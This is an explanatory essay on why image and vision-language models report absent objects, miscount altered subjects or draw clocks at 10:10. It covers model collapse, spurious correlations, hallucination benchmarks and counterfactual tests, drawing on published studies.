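Imagine a generator that has learned the correct share of giraffe pictures, 1 in 10,000, and a second generator trained only on 10,000 pictures made by the first. The expected number of giraffes in those pictures is one, but the chance of getting none is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the second generator never learns what a giraffe looks like, and neither does any later generator trained only on its predecessor's pictures. A class with a share of 2 percent would have about 200 pictures and almost no chance of disappearing in the same round. Chance alone therefore tends to remove the rarest things first, even if every generator reproduces the proportions in its training set perfectly.

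In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse. At first the model loses rare cases. Later its output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data. The researchers attribute the collapse mainly to the limited size of each sample, and partly to models that can't represent the data exactly or don't learn it perfectly.

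In their main experiment, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting real text. The first model scored 34. Later models trained without any of the original articles scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, later models did only slightly worse than the first.

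The 2024 reply "Is model collapse inevitable?", cited in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025), proposes accumulating real and synthetic data instead of replacing one with the other. Papers on the two sides of this debate disagree less than their titles suggest, because they make different assumptions about what happens to the old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that when synthetic data replaces everything in each round, theory shows that variety must eventually disappear, however powerful the model. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports that several studies have shown that accumulating the data prevents complete collapse.

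Synthetic pictures mostly add to the photographs on the web rather than replace them, so total collapse is less likely than the replacement experiments imply. But dataset builders choose what to keep, and a filter that selects clean, typical pictures could discard real ones in favour of synthetic ones.

A generator can avoid complete collapse and still lose part of what was in its original data. Zhang, Du and Luhan repeatedly trained generators on a mixture of fresh real examples and the previous model's output, and distorted some of the generated examples between rounds. In a test with small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags after six rounds, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its original level. Someone who only counted bags would have missed the loss. The main experiments used only 128 training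 examples per round, so the rate of loss probably doesn't carry over to collections of billions of examples, but counting categories might still hide losses there.

Keeping the original data also preserves its skew. If a builder adds synthetic pictures to COCO in the same proportions and never deletes anything, giraffes will remain in the dataset, but their share will still be 215 times too high for users who photograph a giraffe in one of every 10,000 pictures.

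## Why does a model report sheep in an empty meadow?

Sheep usually stand on grass, and people are more likely to photograph a green hill when there are sheep on it. In a collection of such pictures, grass can become a sign of sheep. A model that learns to recognise the grass will report sheep on empty hills. This can happen even if the training set has the right number of sheep, unlike errors that come from a wrong base rate.

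### Sheep on empty hills, cats in the house

In a 2018 AI Weirdness post about Azure, Janelle Shane described zooming in on a photograph of green hills, checking every speck for the sheep that the service had reported, and finding none. Azure also reported sheep in a second photograph, although the nearest ones were outside the frame. It reported sheep in every landscape of this type that she tried.

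Models also made the opposite mistake, failing to recognize real sheep in unusual places. They labeled sheep indoors as cats, and sheep in someone's arms or on a leash as dogs. They sometimes labeled sheep in water as birds or polar bears, and they labeled sheep painted orange as flowers. The goats in trees that were labeled as birds or giraffes fit the same pattern.

Shane concluded that the model had learned "sheep" as a sort of "treeless grassiness". She based this only on the outputs, and because she used both Azure and NeuralTalk2, it isn't clear which program made each of the later mistakes. But the two kinds of error together support her conclusion. If the only problem were too many sheep pictures in the training data, the model should report sheep too often everywhere, including indoors.

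Huang (2024) gives a similar example in *OPCap*, where a captioning model described a cat wearing a tie as a person wearing a tie. Huang attributes the error to the many people in ties in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

### How grass comes to mean sheep

The table shows two invented training sets of 1,000 pictures. Both have 100 pictures with sheep and 100 with green hills, but only the first set usually shows the two together.

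| | Usual set: sheep | Usual set: no sheep | Mixed set: sheep | Mixed set: no sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green hills | 95 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Anywhere else | 5 | 895 | 90 | 810 |

In the usual set, a model that answers "sheep" for every green hill and "no sheep" for everything else gets 990 pictures right. A model that looks for the animal might not do much better, because distant sheep and distant rocks both look like a few white dots. If it makes eight mistakes, it gets 992 right. In the mixed set, answering "sheep" for every green hill gets only 820 right, which is worse than always answering "no sheep".

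Training doesn't separate the grass from the animal because the penalty depends only on whether the answer is right. Once a model has learned to report sheep whenever a picture shows grass, it gets only 10 of the 1,000 pictures wrong, so few penalties push it to learn anything else. Grass is also easier to learn than sheep because it is always green and fills half the picture, while sheep vary in size and pose.

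A model will probably learn something about both the wool and the grass, and add the evidence together. A sheep on a grassy hill gets a high score for "sheep" because both are present. An empty hill gets only the part of the score that comes from the grass, but that may be enough for the model to report a sheep. A sheep in a kitchen gets only the part that comes from the wool, and the kitchen counts in favour of a cat.

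The link between grass and sheep is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training set but not in general. Sheep do live on grass, but most grass has no sheep on it.

Using the surroundings to identify an object is often sensible. A small grey lump next to a keyboard is probably a mouse, and a model that ignored the keyboard would miss some mice. Errors arise when the surroundings outweigh the visible evidence of the object.

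### Animals in front of a new camera

Camera traps allow a more controlled test than odd photographs from the internet. Biologists fix these cameras in one place, and heat or movement triggers them, so the background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the subject. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites to recognise 15 classes of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same sites and on pictures from nine new sites.

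| Percent of animals misidentified | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06 | 41.04 |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 |

Cropping reduced the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, so the surroundings probably caused part of the failure. They can't easily explain all of it, because the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites when little background was left. Changes in lighting, camera type and angle could account for the rest. Cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large picture, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with misleading backgrounds.

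Each site had its own mix of animals, so a classifier could do well at a familiar site by learning that the animal in a particular gully is usually a bobcat. Beery and colleagues didn't test directly whether their classifier had learned this. But they found that the overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new sites, so a change in base rates is an unlikely explanation.

More pictures from the same cameras made little difference. The classifier identified 80.6 percent of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on a quarter of the pictures, 83.0 percent with half, and 83.4 percent with all of them.

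The paper also shows how Clarifai, a commercial service, labelled three photographs of cows. It identified a cow in a pasture with 99 percent confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and in another seaside picture its most specific label for the animal was "mammal". Three photographs can't show how often this happens, but the two seaside mistakes are the same kind as Shane's indoor sheep.

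### Counting the objects that captions invent

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised a way to measure how often captions mention things that aren't there. They called it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It covers the 80 classes in COCO's released data and works in three steps:

1. A program lists the objects in the model's caption. It turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It also treats "hot dog" as one thing, so that nobody gets a phantom dog with their lunch.
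2. The program lists the objects in the picture, using both COCO's outlines and the captions people wrote for it. It needs both because people leave things out of captions, and because the outlines cover dining tables but not the coffee tables that people also call "tables".
3. Any object on the first list but not the second counts as invented.

There are two versions of the score:

CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

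CHAIRs = captions with an invented object / all captions

For example, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for an image with no bench. The model invented one of the three objects in the caption, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1.

Depending on the model, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions on the standard COCO test had at least one invented object. Models that scored better on the usual caption measures generally invented fewer objects, but there were exceptions. One of those measures, CIDEr, scores how closely a caption matches what people wrote about the same picture. The caption with the phantom bench scored 0.87, while another model's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54.

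Rohrbach and colleagues also compared ordinary training with training that directly rewards a high CIDEr score:

| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, rewarded for it | Captions with invented objects, ordinary training (%) | Captions with invented objects, rewarded for CIDEr (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
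| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

Every model's CIDEr score rose, and three of the five also invented more objects. The researchers suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise invented objects enough. If so, a model scores better on average by adding a likely object, much as it does by answering "sheep" for green hills.

The invented objects generally fitted the scene. Dining tables were the most common for nearly every model, often following the words "sitting" or "on top of". Captions for pictures of cats mentioned laptops that weren't there, and captions for pictures of dogs mentioned absent chairs. To test what happens when the usual pairs change, the researchers used a version of COCO whose training captions never mention together certain pairs of objects that appear together in the test captions. The share of captions with an invented object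 rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent for TopDown and from 15.4 to 21.3 percent for FC. A fourth model, NBT, improved, but the comparison was unfair because its object detector had been trained on some of the test pictures.

### Visual mistakes and habits of language

A captioning model can report a fork that isn't in the picture because something there looks like one, or because "fork" often follows "a plate of food with broccoli and a". To tell these causes apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two simpler models: an image model that predicted objects from the picture alone, and a language model that predicted each word only from the words before it. If the language model ranked the wrong word highly and the image model gave it a low probability, the preceding words were the more likely cause. For the plate of broccoli, the language model ranked "fork" first, while the image model predicted a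 bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

They then removed components from TopDown one at a time, producing five versions. The full version invented objects in 10.8 percent of its captions (in a separate run from the one in the table), and the worst versions did so in 25.7 percent. Versions that invented less tended to make the image model's kind of mistake, while the others tended to make the language model's. A single model also changed this way as it learned, making mistakes that followed language early in training and the picture later.

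Co-occurrence may cause image mistakes as well as language mistakes. The image model also learned from COCO, so it could predict a fork because it recognised a plate. Grass and sheep can occur together in the pictures, in the sentences or in both.

### Choosing the missing object on purpose

By 2023, vision-language models could write much longer descriptions, which made CHAIR harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found invented objects in 32.7 percent of the LLaVA model's responses when they asked for a "short caption" and 62.7 percent when they asked for a "brief description". The descriptions averaged 91 words and the captions 64, so the model had more chances to be wrong in the descriptions.

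Their alternative, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of 500 COCO pictures gets six questions, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside what is in the picture. The table shows how often two models answered "yes" about an absent object, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

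| How the absent objects were chosen | InstructBLIP (%) | MiniGPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 27 |
| Most common overall | 31 | 46 |
| Most often seen with what is there | 45 | 50 |

Three other models, including LLaVA, answered "yes" to at least 95 percent of all questions, so their results show little about which objects a model invents.

For InstructBLIP, common objects raised the error rate by 15 points, and objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture raised it by another 13. For MiniGPT-4, the second increase was only 4 points. But POPE doesn't fully separate frequency from co-occurrence, because it ranks objects by how often they appear with those in the picture. People and chairs appear with almost everything, so they rank high even if they have no special connection to the scene.

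For *VALOR-EVAL*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead chose photographs in which an object appeared with a rare companion and without its usual ones, then asked models to describe them. For LLaVA-1.5, faithfulness, the share of mentioned objects that were really there, fell from 84.5 percent on random pictures to 72.1 percent on the chosen ones. It fell less for InstructBLIP, from 76.5 to 74.5 percent, and for GPT-4V, from 64.1 to 61.6 percent. Each set had just 50 pictures, and the chosen ones contained about 1.7 more objects on average, so the two smaller drops are weak evidence that rare combinations cause more errors.

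VALOR-EVAL uses GPT-4 to match the objects in a description with those in the picture, so unlike CHAIR, it isn't limited to COCO's 80 classes. On 20 pictures labelled by the researchers, it scored 82 percent at catching the objects GPT-4V had invented, while CHAIR scored 6 percent. CHAIR would miss a phantom squirrel, for instance, because COCO has no squirrel class. *SARGO* (2026) still uses CHAIR to test recent models, including Qwen3-VL.

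A model can also avoid phantom objects by describing very little. A model called Emu2 mentioned only 14.1 percent of what the chosen pictures contained, but 94.2 percent of the objects it mentioned were there. GPT-4V mentioned more of the contents, 38.8 percent, but only 61.6 percent of the objects it mentioned were there.

### Models from 2025

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, deal with POPE's problem of common objects by using pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

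PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The fraction compares how often two things appear together with how often they would by chance, so an object does not score higher just because it is common. In the usual set of sheep pictures, 9.5 percent show hills and sheep together, against 1 percent expected by chance, so the fraction is 9.5. In the mixed set the fraction is 1, which makes the PMI zero.

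The HalluScope test has four questions for each picture. For a photograph of a baseball game, the first three are about a bat (which is there), a statue (which isn't) and a baseball cap (which isn't there but would fit the scene). The fourth assumes that the cap is there and asks which logo is on it. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on 3,000 COCO pictures. In the last column, an answer is wrong if it accepts the false assumption.

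| Model | Object is there | Random absent object | Absent object that fits | Question assumes absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.2 | 8.9 | 45.4 | 93.7 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.5 | 14.4 | 38.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.0 | 2.8 | 18.5 | 35.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.4 | 5.9 | 35.1 | 58.4 |

Two models from 2025, InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, were about six times as likely to report an absent object if it fitted the scene as if it didn't. Qwen2.5-VL made this mistake more often than its predecessor, so newer models weren't always better. Every model did worst on questions with a false assumption, which fits Shane's explanation of why Visual Chatbot reported giraffes when asked "how many giraffes".

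Some of the increase for objects that fit the scene may have other causes. A baseball cap resembles a batting helmet, so a model could mistake a helmet for a cap. The researchers also relied partly on other models to confirm that an object was absent. If those models missed a real cap, a correct report would be counted as an error, and a cap is much more likely than a statue to be at a baseball game.

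*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) also tested larger models, including GPT-5. It took 50 questions from POPE and changed only the object in each one. For a rural picture with a cow in it, "Is there a truck in the image?" became "Is there a sheep in the image?" Other replacements were objects that were present but out of place. GPT-5's score fell from 100 to about 61, where guessing would get roughly 50. The pictures hadn't changed, so the drop must come from the choice of objects. But the researchers picked the replacements by hand, and some of the errors may come from visual resemblance, since a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck.

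Their full test has 2,000 questions about COCO pictures, half about absent objects that suit the scene and half about present objects that don't. GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6. Qwen3-VL's detailed results imply that it reported about 15 percent of the absent objects and missed about 25 percent of the present ones. Modern models may therefore fail to recognise an out-of-place object, like the sheep called a cat, at least as often as they report an absent one, like the phantom sheep. However, the present objects also tended to be the smaller ones in their pictures, which made them harder to recognise too. These scores may not apply to the newer models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.

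### How much does co-occurrence explain?

Co-occurrence clearly affects which absent objects a model falsely reports, but the tests don't show what share of all phantom objects it causes. HalluScope deliberately tests for the absent object a model is most likely to report, so error rates on it are probably higher than in ordinary use.

Changing the pairs in the training data is a more direct test of cause. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, swapped objects in training captions so that objects were paired more evenly. For example, a person playing with a dog became a fork playing with a dog. They also gave the captioning models a list of the objects a detector had found. With one model, the list alone reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 10.1 to 6.4 percent, and evening out the pairs as well reduced it to 5.9 percent. With another,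 the share fell from 9.1 to 7.1 percent with the list alone, and to 6.2 percent with both changes.

Better information about the picture therefore helped more than removing the link between objects. Biten and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to faulty recognition. But the experiment may understate the effect of co-occurrence, because the models had learned the usual pairs before the researchers began swapping them.

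Surroundings also matter when the number of training pictures stays fixed. *SpurLens* (2025) compared pictures without a given object, some of which contained something associated with it. Models reported the missing object significantly more often when the associated thing was there. When LLaVA was tested on birds, the strongest cue was a bird feeder.

More recent work suggests that a model can detect that an object is missing and still report it. *NoLan* (2026) examined pictures for which LLaVA-1.5 gave false answers about objects, and found that the model's image-processing component could usually detect whether the object was there. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) traces the problem to the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into words. When a picture contained a remote control, that layer gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop" than to absent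 objects that rarely appear with a remote. On this account, co-occurrence still causes the error, but it does so when the model produces words, after it has processed the picture correctly.

Spurious correlations can combine with other causes. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) lists several that researchers have proposed, including too much reliance on language, errors in how a model generates text, poor visual features and a mismatch between how it represents pictures and words. These causes are hard to separate because, when a picture is unclear, a model relies more on what usually appears together. *DO-Bench* (2026) found that both the visibility of the evidence and the strength of the context affected how often models invented objects. A model is therefore more likely to mistake a white dot for a sheep on a green hill than in a car park, and more likely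 still if the hill is in fog.

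## Do today's large models still make these errors?

On July 31, 2023, a giraffe at Brights Zoo in Tennessee gave birth to a calf with no spots. The previous spotless calf was probably born in Tokyo in 1972, so image models had almost certainly learned only from giraffes with spots. Janelle Shane showed photographs of the plain brown calf to two 2023 models, MMICL and InstructBLIP, and described the results on AI Weirdness.

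MMICL reported a giraffe standing next to a fence in a zoo enclosure. It gave the same answer when asked what was unusual about that, and again when told that the giraffe had no spots. InstructBLIP once answered that the giraffe was brown, a rare colour compared with the usual spots. When asked again, it described the coat as spotted or striped, or said that the giraffe was wearing a coat. When asked whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", it chose striped, but it chose spotted when that option came first. It gave the same range of answers about an ordinary baby giraffe, so its one good answer was probably luck.

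Shane called her test "entirely unscientific". She tested two models on one unusual animal and was looking for their worst answers. She chose those models because their online demos let her type her own questions. She suggested that models do best on images they have seen before and tend to give the most likely answer even when it is wrong.

### Dogs with five legs

Photographs of spotless giraffes are too scarce for a proper test, so researchers make counterfactual images, pictures altered to contradict what is usual. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used 464 pictures, most of them counterfactual, each at three sizes.

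To make the animal pictures, the researchers asked one model for a list of 100 well-known species, then had an image generator draw each from the side and add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 pictures, 68 of mammals with five legs and 23 of birds with three. They altered shoe and car logos in a similar way, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo.

They drew the other pictures with computer code, including flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with one piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. They also changed optical illusions so that the textbook answer was wrong, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours.

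Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which were leading models in early 2025. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas earlier tests had often put a false statement in the question.

On unaltered pictures, all five models named the subject and counted correctly every time. On the main test, their accuracy averaged 17.05 percent, and 75.70 percent of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted. Accuracy for five-legged mammals was 2.50 percent.

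| Subject | Correct (%) | Expected wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average | 17.05 | 75.70 |

If anything, the average overstates how well the models did. The illusion questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get half of them right, and that row also includes unaltered illusions. Without that row, the average is 11.4 percent. GPT-4.1 got 92 percent of the original illusions right and 5 percent of the altered ones, so it was mostly giving the textbook answer whatever the picture showed. Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, did better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

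The researchers invented the grid patterns for the test, and no model could have learned them in training. The models still often gave the number that would have fitted the neighbouring cells. So a model can also pick up a wrong expectation from the picture itself, which better training data might not prevent.

Vo and colleagues then cut the object out of its background or, in the pictures drawn with code, removed or changed the surroundings. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14 percent, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 75.70 to 35.12 percent. The improvement resembles that in the camera-trap experiment, where cropping a picture to the animal removed part of the error. But other wrong answers rose from about 7 to 27 percent, so the models replaced the familiar answer with a different wrong one almost as often as with the right one.

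### Are the models just bad at counting?

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count. A model that couldn't count legs could still answer correctly for every normal dog by recognising it as a dog and saying "four".

To help separate bias from poor counting, Vo and colleagues recorded how often the answers matched the usual number. A model that simply miscounts should make scattered errors, such as reporting three or six legs for a five-legged dog. Instead, nearly all the wrong answers about animals gave the usual number. This is good evidence that the models used what they knew about animals, but it doesn't show that they could have counted the legs, because a model that can't make out the legs may also guess the usual number.

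Their most direct evidence comes from inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers that the model's image component produces, and the classifier told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26 percent accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71 percent, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43 percent of the five-legged animals. The information seems to have been present in the model without affecting its answer.

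There are two reasons for caution. The classifier had 5,598 training pictures for this one question, and it may have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as the extra leg. The complete model also scored only 65.52 percent at telling four plain rectangles from five. Plain rectangles have no usual number, so some of its trouble was with counting.

The altered pictures were clear enough for people to count the animals' legs. When 78 people saw the animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds, those given 2 seconds counted correctly in 93.75 percent of the altered pictures. Those given 0.2 seconds were correct in only 50 percent, and about a third of their answers gave the animal's usual number of legs, so people seem to make the same mistake as the models when they get only a glimpse.

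The models' average accuracy fell by 4.49 points when the researchers wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture. Poor counting can't explain this drop either, because the objects were as easy to count as before.

A hint helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. The researchers showed both models labelled examples of a normal animal and a five-legged one, and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.52 to 60.81 percent, so it could often count the legs correctly with the hint. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97.25 to 13.04 percent, but its accuracy reached only 8.30 percent, and nearly four-fifths of its answers were now some other wrong number. o4-mini was therefore also poor at counting, which was hard to see when it almost always gave the usual number.

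Models trained to mark the position of each object did much better. Molmo-72B answered correctly for 48.90 percent of the altered animals overall and 90.11 percent when it marked the legs before answering. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model, got 74.36 percent. Vo and colleagues conclude that the kind of training matters more than size here. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the argument about counting, because marking each leg both gives the model practice at counting and stops it from answering immediately.

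### Later models

Vo and colleagues also ran their test on two models from later in 2025. Grok-4 scored 17.71 percent and GPT-5 scored 30.72 percent. GPT-5 had improved a lot on the chess pictures, getting 84.72 percent right, but hardly at all on the animals with an extra leg, where it got 4.76 percent right.

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one in which a single feature has the wrong count, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. They kept most counts small because models count small numbers best. Each question offered four answers, including the true number and the usual one. The study first appeared in May 2026, and the scores here come from a revised version that includes models released as late as July.

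The 16 models averaged 91.6 percent on normal pictures and 49.5 percent on altered ones. The majority answer of 25 people per picture scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent, though one person alone would probably do slightly worse.

Anthropic's Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9 percent, but only 47.5 percent on altered ones. Two open models from 2026 did best on the altered pictures. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6 percent and Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from July, also scored below the best open models on altered pictures.

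When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have given it 33 percent of the time.

The difference between the 49.5 percent and the 17.05 percent from 2025 doesn't show how much the problem has shrunk, because the pictures are different. A giraffe with five heads is probably easier to notice than a dog with five legs. GPT-5's score is better evidence of progress, because it was given the same test as the older models.

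These scores may also be lower than users would get, because the researchers turned off the models' reasoning, the text a model can generate to work through a question before answering. Turning it on in four of the open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. The researchers don't report the same comparison for Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

The models made more errors when a part was missing than when one had been added. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a missing part, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with an extra one. Missing parts are also more likely than extra ones to be a problem outside a laboratory. A vet may well photograph a three-legged dog, for example, and an inspector may want to know whether a machine has lost a bolt.

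Counting ability still mattered. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69 percent when the right answer was two, but only 20 percent when it was seven or more. This may partly explain why accuracy was lowest for insects and other crawling creatures, at about 20 percent, and reached 82 percent for houses and other buildings.

The two studies differ on whether larger models do better. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models in the same family generally did better on altered pictures, with Gemma-3 as the exception. Vo and colleagues found that larger models gave the expected wrong answer more often. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did so 67.94 percent of the time, compared with 52.56 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. The newer families may have had better training. Size alone hasn't solved the problem, and Kamath and colleagues found much the same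 for spatial language and negation.

The studies agree more on where the expectation comes from. The models seem to recognise the animal from the picture and then recall its usual number of legs. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The gain was probably small because a feather or a paw is often enough to identify the animal.

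A training set full of four-legged dogs isn't skewed, since nearly all dogs have four legs. A model that always answered "four" would be right about almost every dog its users photographed. A model errs when it gives that base rate too much weight even though the picture clearly shows a different number.

### Common things and rare things

Models also do worse on things that rarely appear in their training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues make this point in the title of a 2024 paper, "No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data: Pretraining Concept Frequency Determines Multimodal Model Performance", which *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) cites. A "zero-shot" task is one for which the model has had no specific training examples.

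"Exponential" means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. Suppose that ten times as many pictures of an animal raise a model's accuracy on it by 10 percentage points. Going from 40 to 70 percent would then take a thousand times as many pictures. That might be possible for dogs, but there may not be that many pictures of the black-footed ferret.

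Later tests found the same pattern. In *GuessBench* (2025), GPT-4o was better at guessing what people had built in Minecraft when the answer was a common word in a large text collection. The correlation was 0.852 or 0.770, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. Both figures are for group averages, which hide much of the variation between individual pictures. The researchers also used the text collection as a stand-in for GPT-4o's own training data.

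Even a common object can be hard for a model to recognise when it appears with something it is rarely paired with in the training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generated pictures of pairs of things and tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, one of LAION's web collections. They scored each pair by its PMI in that collection, the same measure of co-occurrence that HalluScope uses. Accuracy rose with PMI (a correlation of 0.97), with a 14 percent gap between the top and bottom 5 percent of pairs. Adding more pictures of sheep and more pictures of kitchens might therefore not be enough to make a model good at recognising sheep in kitchens.

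These correlations don't prove that rarity in the training data causes the errors. Rare things may be harder for other reasons, such as looking like a more common relative. People find unfamiliar answers harder too. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit several clues. The correlation between how common the answer was and how often solvers found it was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people, so the models depended on familiarity only somewhat more.

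### Clocks at ten past ten

Image generators have the same problem when they have to draw something unusual rather than recognise it. Watch advertisements have shown the time as 10:10 for decades, and experiments have linked that position of the hands to a more positive response from viewers. Generators presumably learned to draw watches at 10:10 from those photographs.

*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image generators on October 7, 2026. Every picture had to show three clocks, and two AI models read the clocks without knowing which generator had made the picture or which times it had been asked for. When the request didn't mention a time, 72 percent of the clocks showed roughly 10:10 (from about 10:06 to 10:14). A working clock is in that range for 8 of every 720 minutes, or about 1 percent of the time.

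Cazzaniga then asked the 20 newest generators for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. He gave the times in digits, described the positions of the hands in words, or added a drawing of the three dials to that description.

| Request | All three clocks right (%) | All three at 10:10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69 |
| Time in digits | 34 | 21 |
| Hands described in words | 30 | 18 |
| Words and a drawing | 75 | 2 |

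Some image generators still make this error, while others mostly don't. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone, and Seedream 5 Pro, Seedream 5 Flash and Nano Banana 2.1 came close. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 unless they were given the drawing. With it, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine pictures right, but the two Flux.2 models still did poorly. Nine pictures per type of request is a small sample, so the exact ranking could change, but the gap between these groups is too large to be chance.

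The tendency to draw 10:10 explains only some of the errors. When the request gave the times in digits, 57 percent of the individual clocks were wrong but only 25 percent showed 10:10, so most of the wrong clocks showed some other time or no readable time. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 when no time was specified, yet in the main test it produced no fully correct picture from digits. It may have learned poorly how the hands relate to the time, which would be a different fault from a bias toward one position.

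*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that image generators often drew clocks at 10:10 when asked for various times. Among the readable clocks, 10:10 was the most common time for Flux.2 (48.0 percent), Gemini's Nano Banana (47.0 percent), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (33.7 percent) and Flux.1 (26.2 percent).

In another well-known case, generators asked for a wine glass filled to the brim have drawn a partly filled one. People usually pour wine to well below the rim, so photographs of a completely full glass are probably scarce. Cazzaniga mentions the glass as an example of written instructions sometimes failing to change what generators draw, but he tested only clocks. His results don't show whether the generators that can now draw a clock showing 2:35 can also draw a full glass.

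### The horse called Friday

Text can produce the same kind of error. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. But the story still looks like the riddle, so a model that has seen the riddle and its answer on the web can wrongly answer that Friday is a horse.

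*Phantom Recall* (2025) tested 11 language models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models solved almost all the originals but did much worse on the altered ones, often because they gave the solution to the original puzzle.

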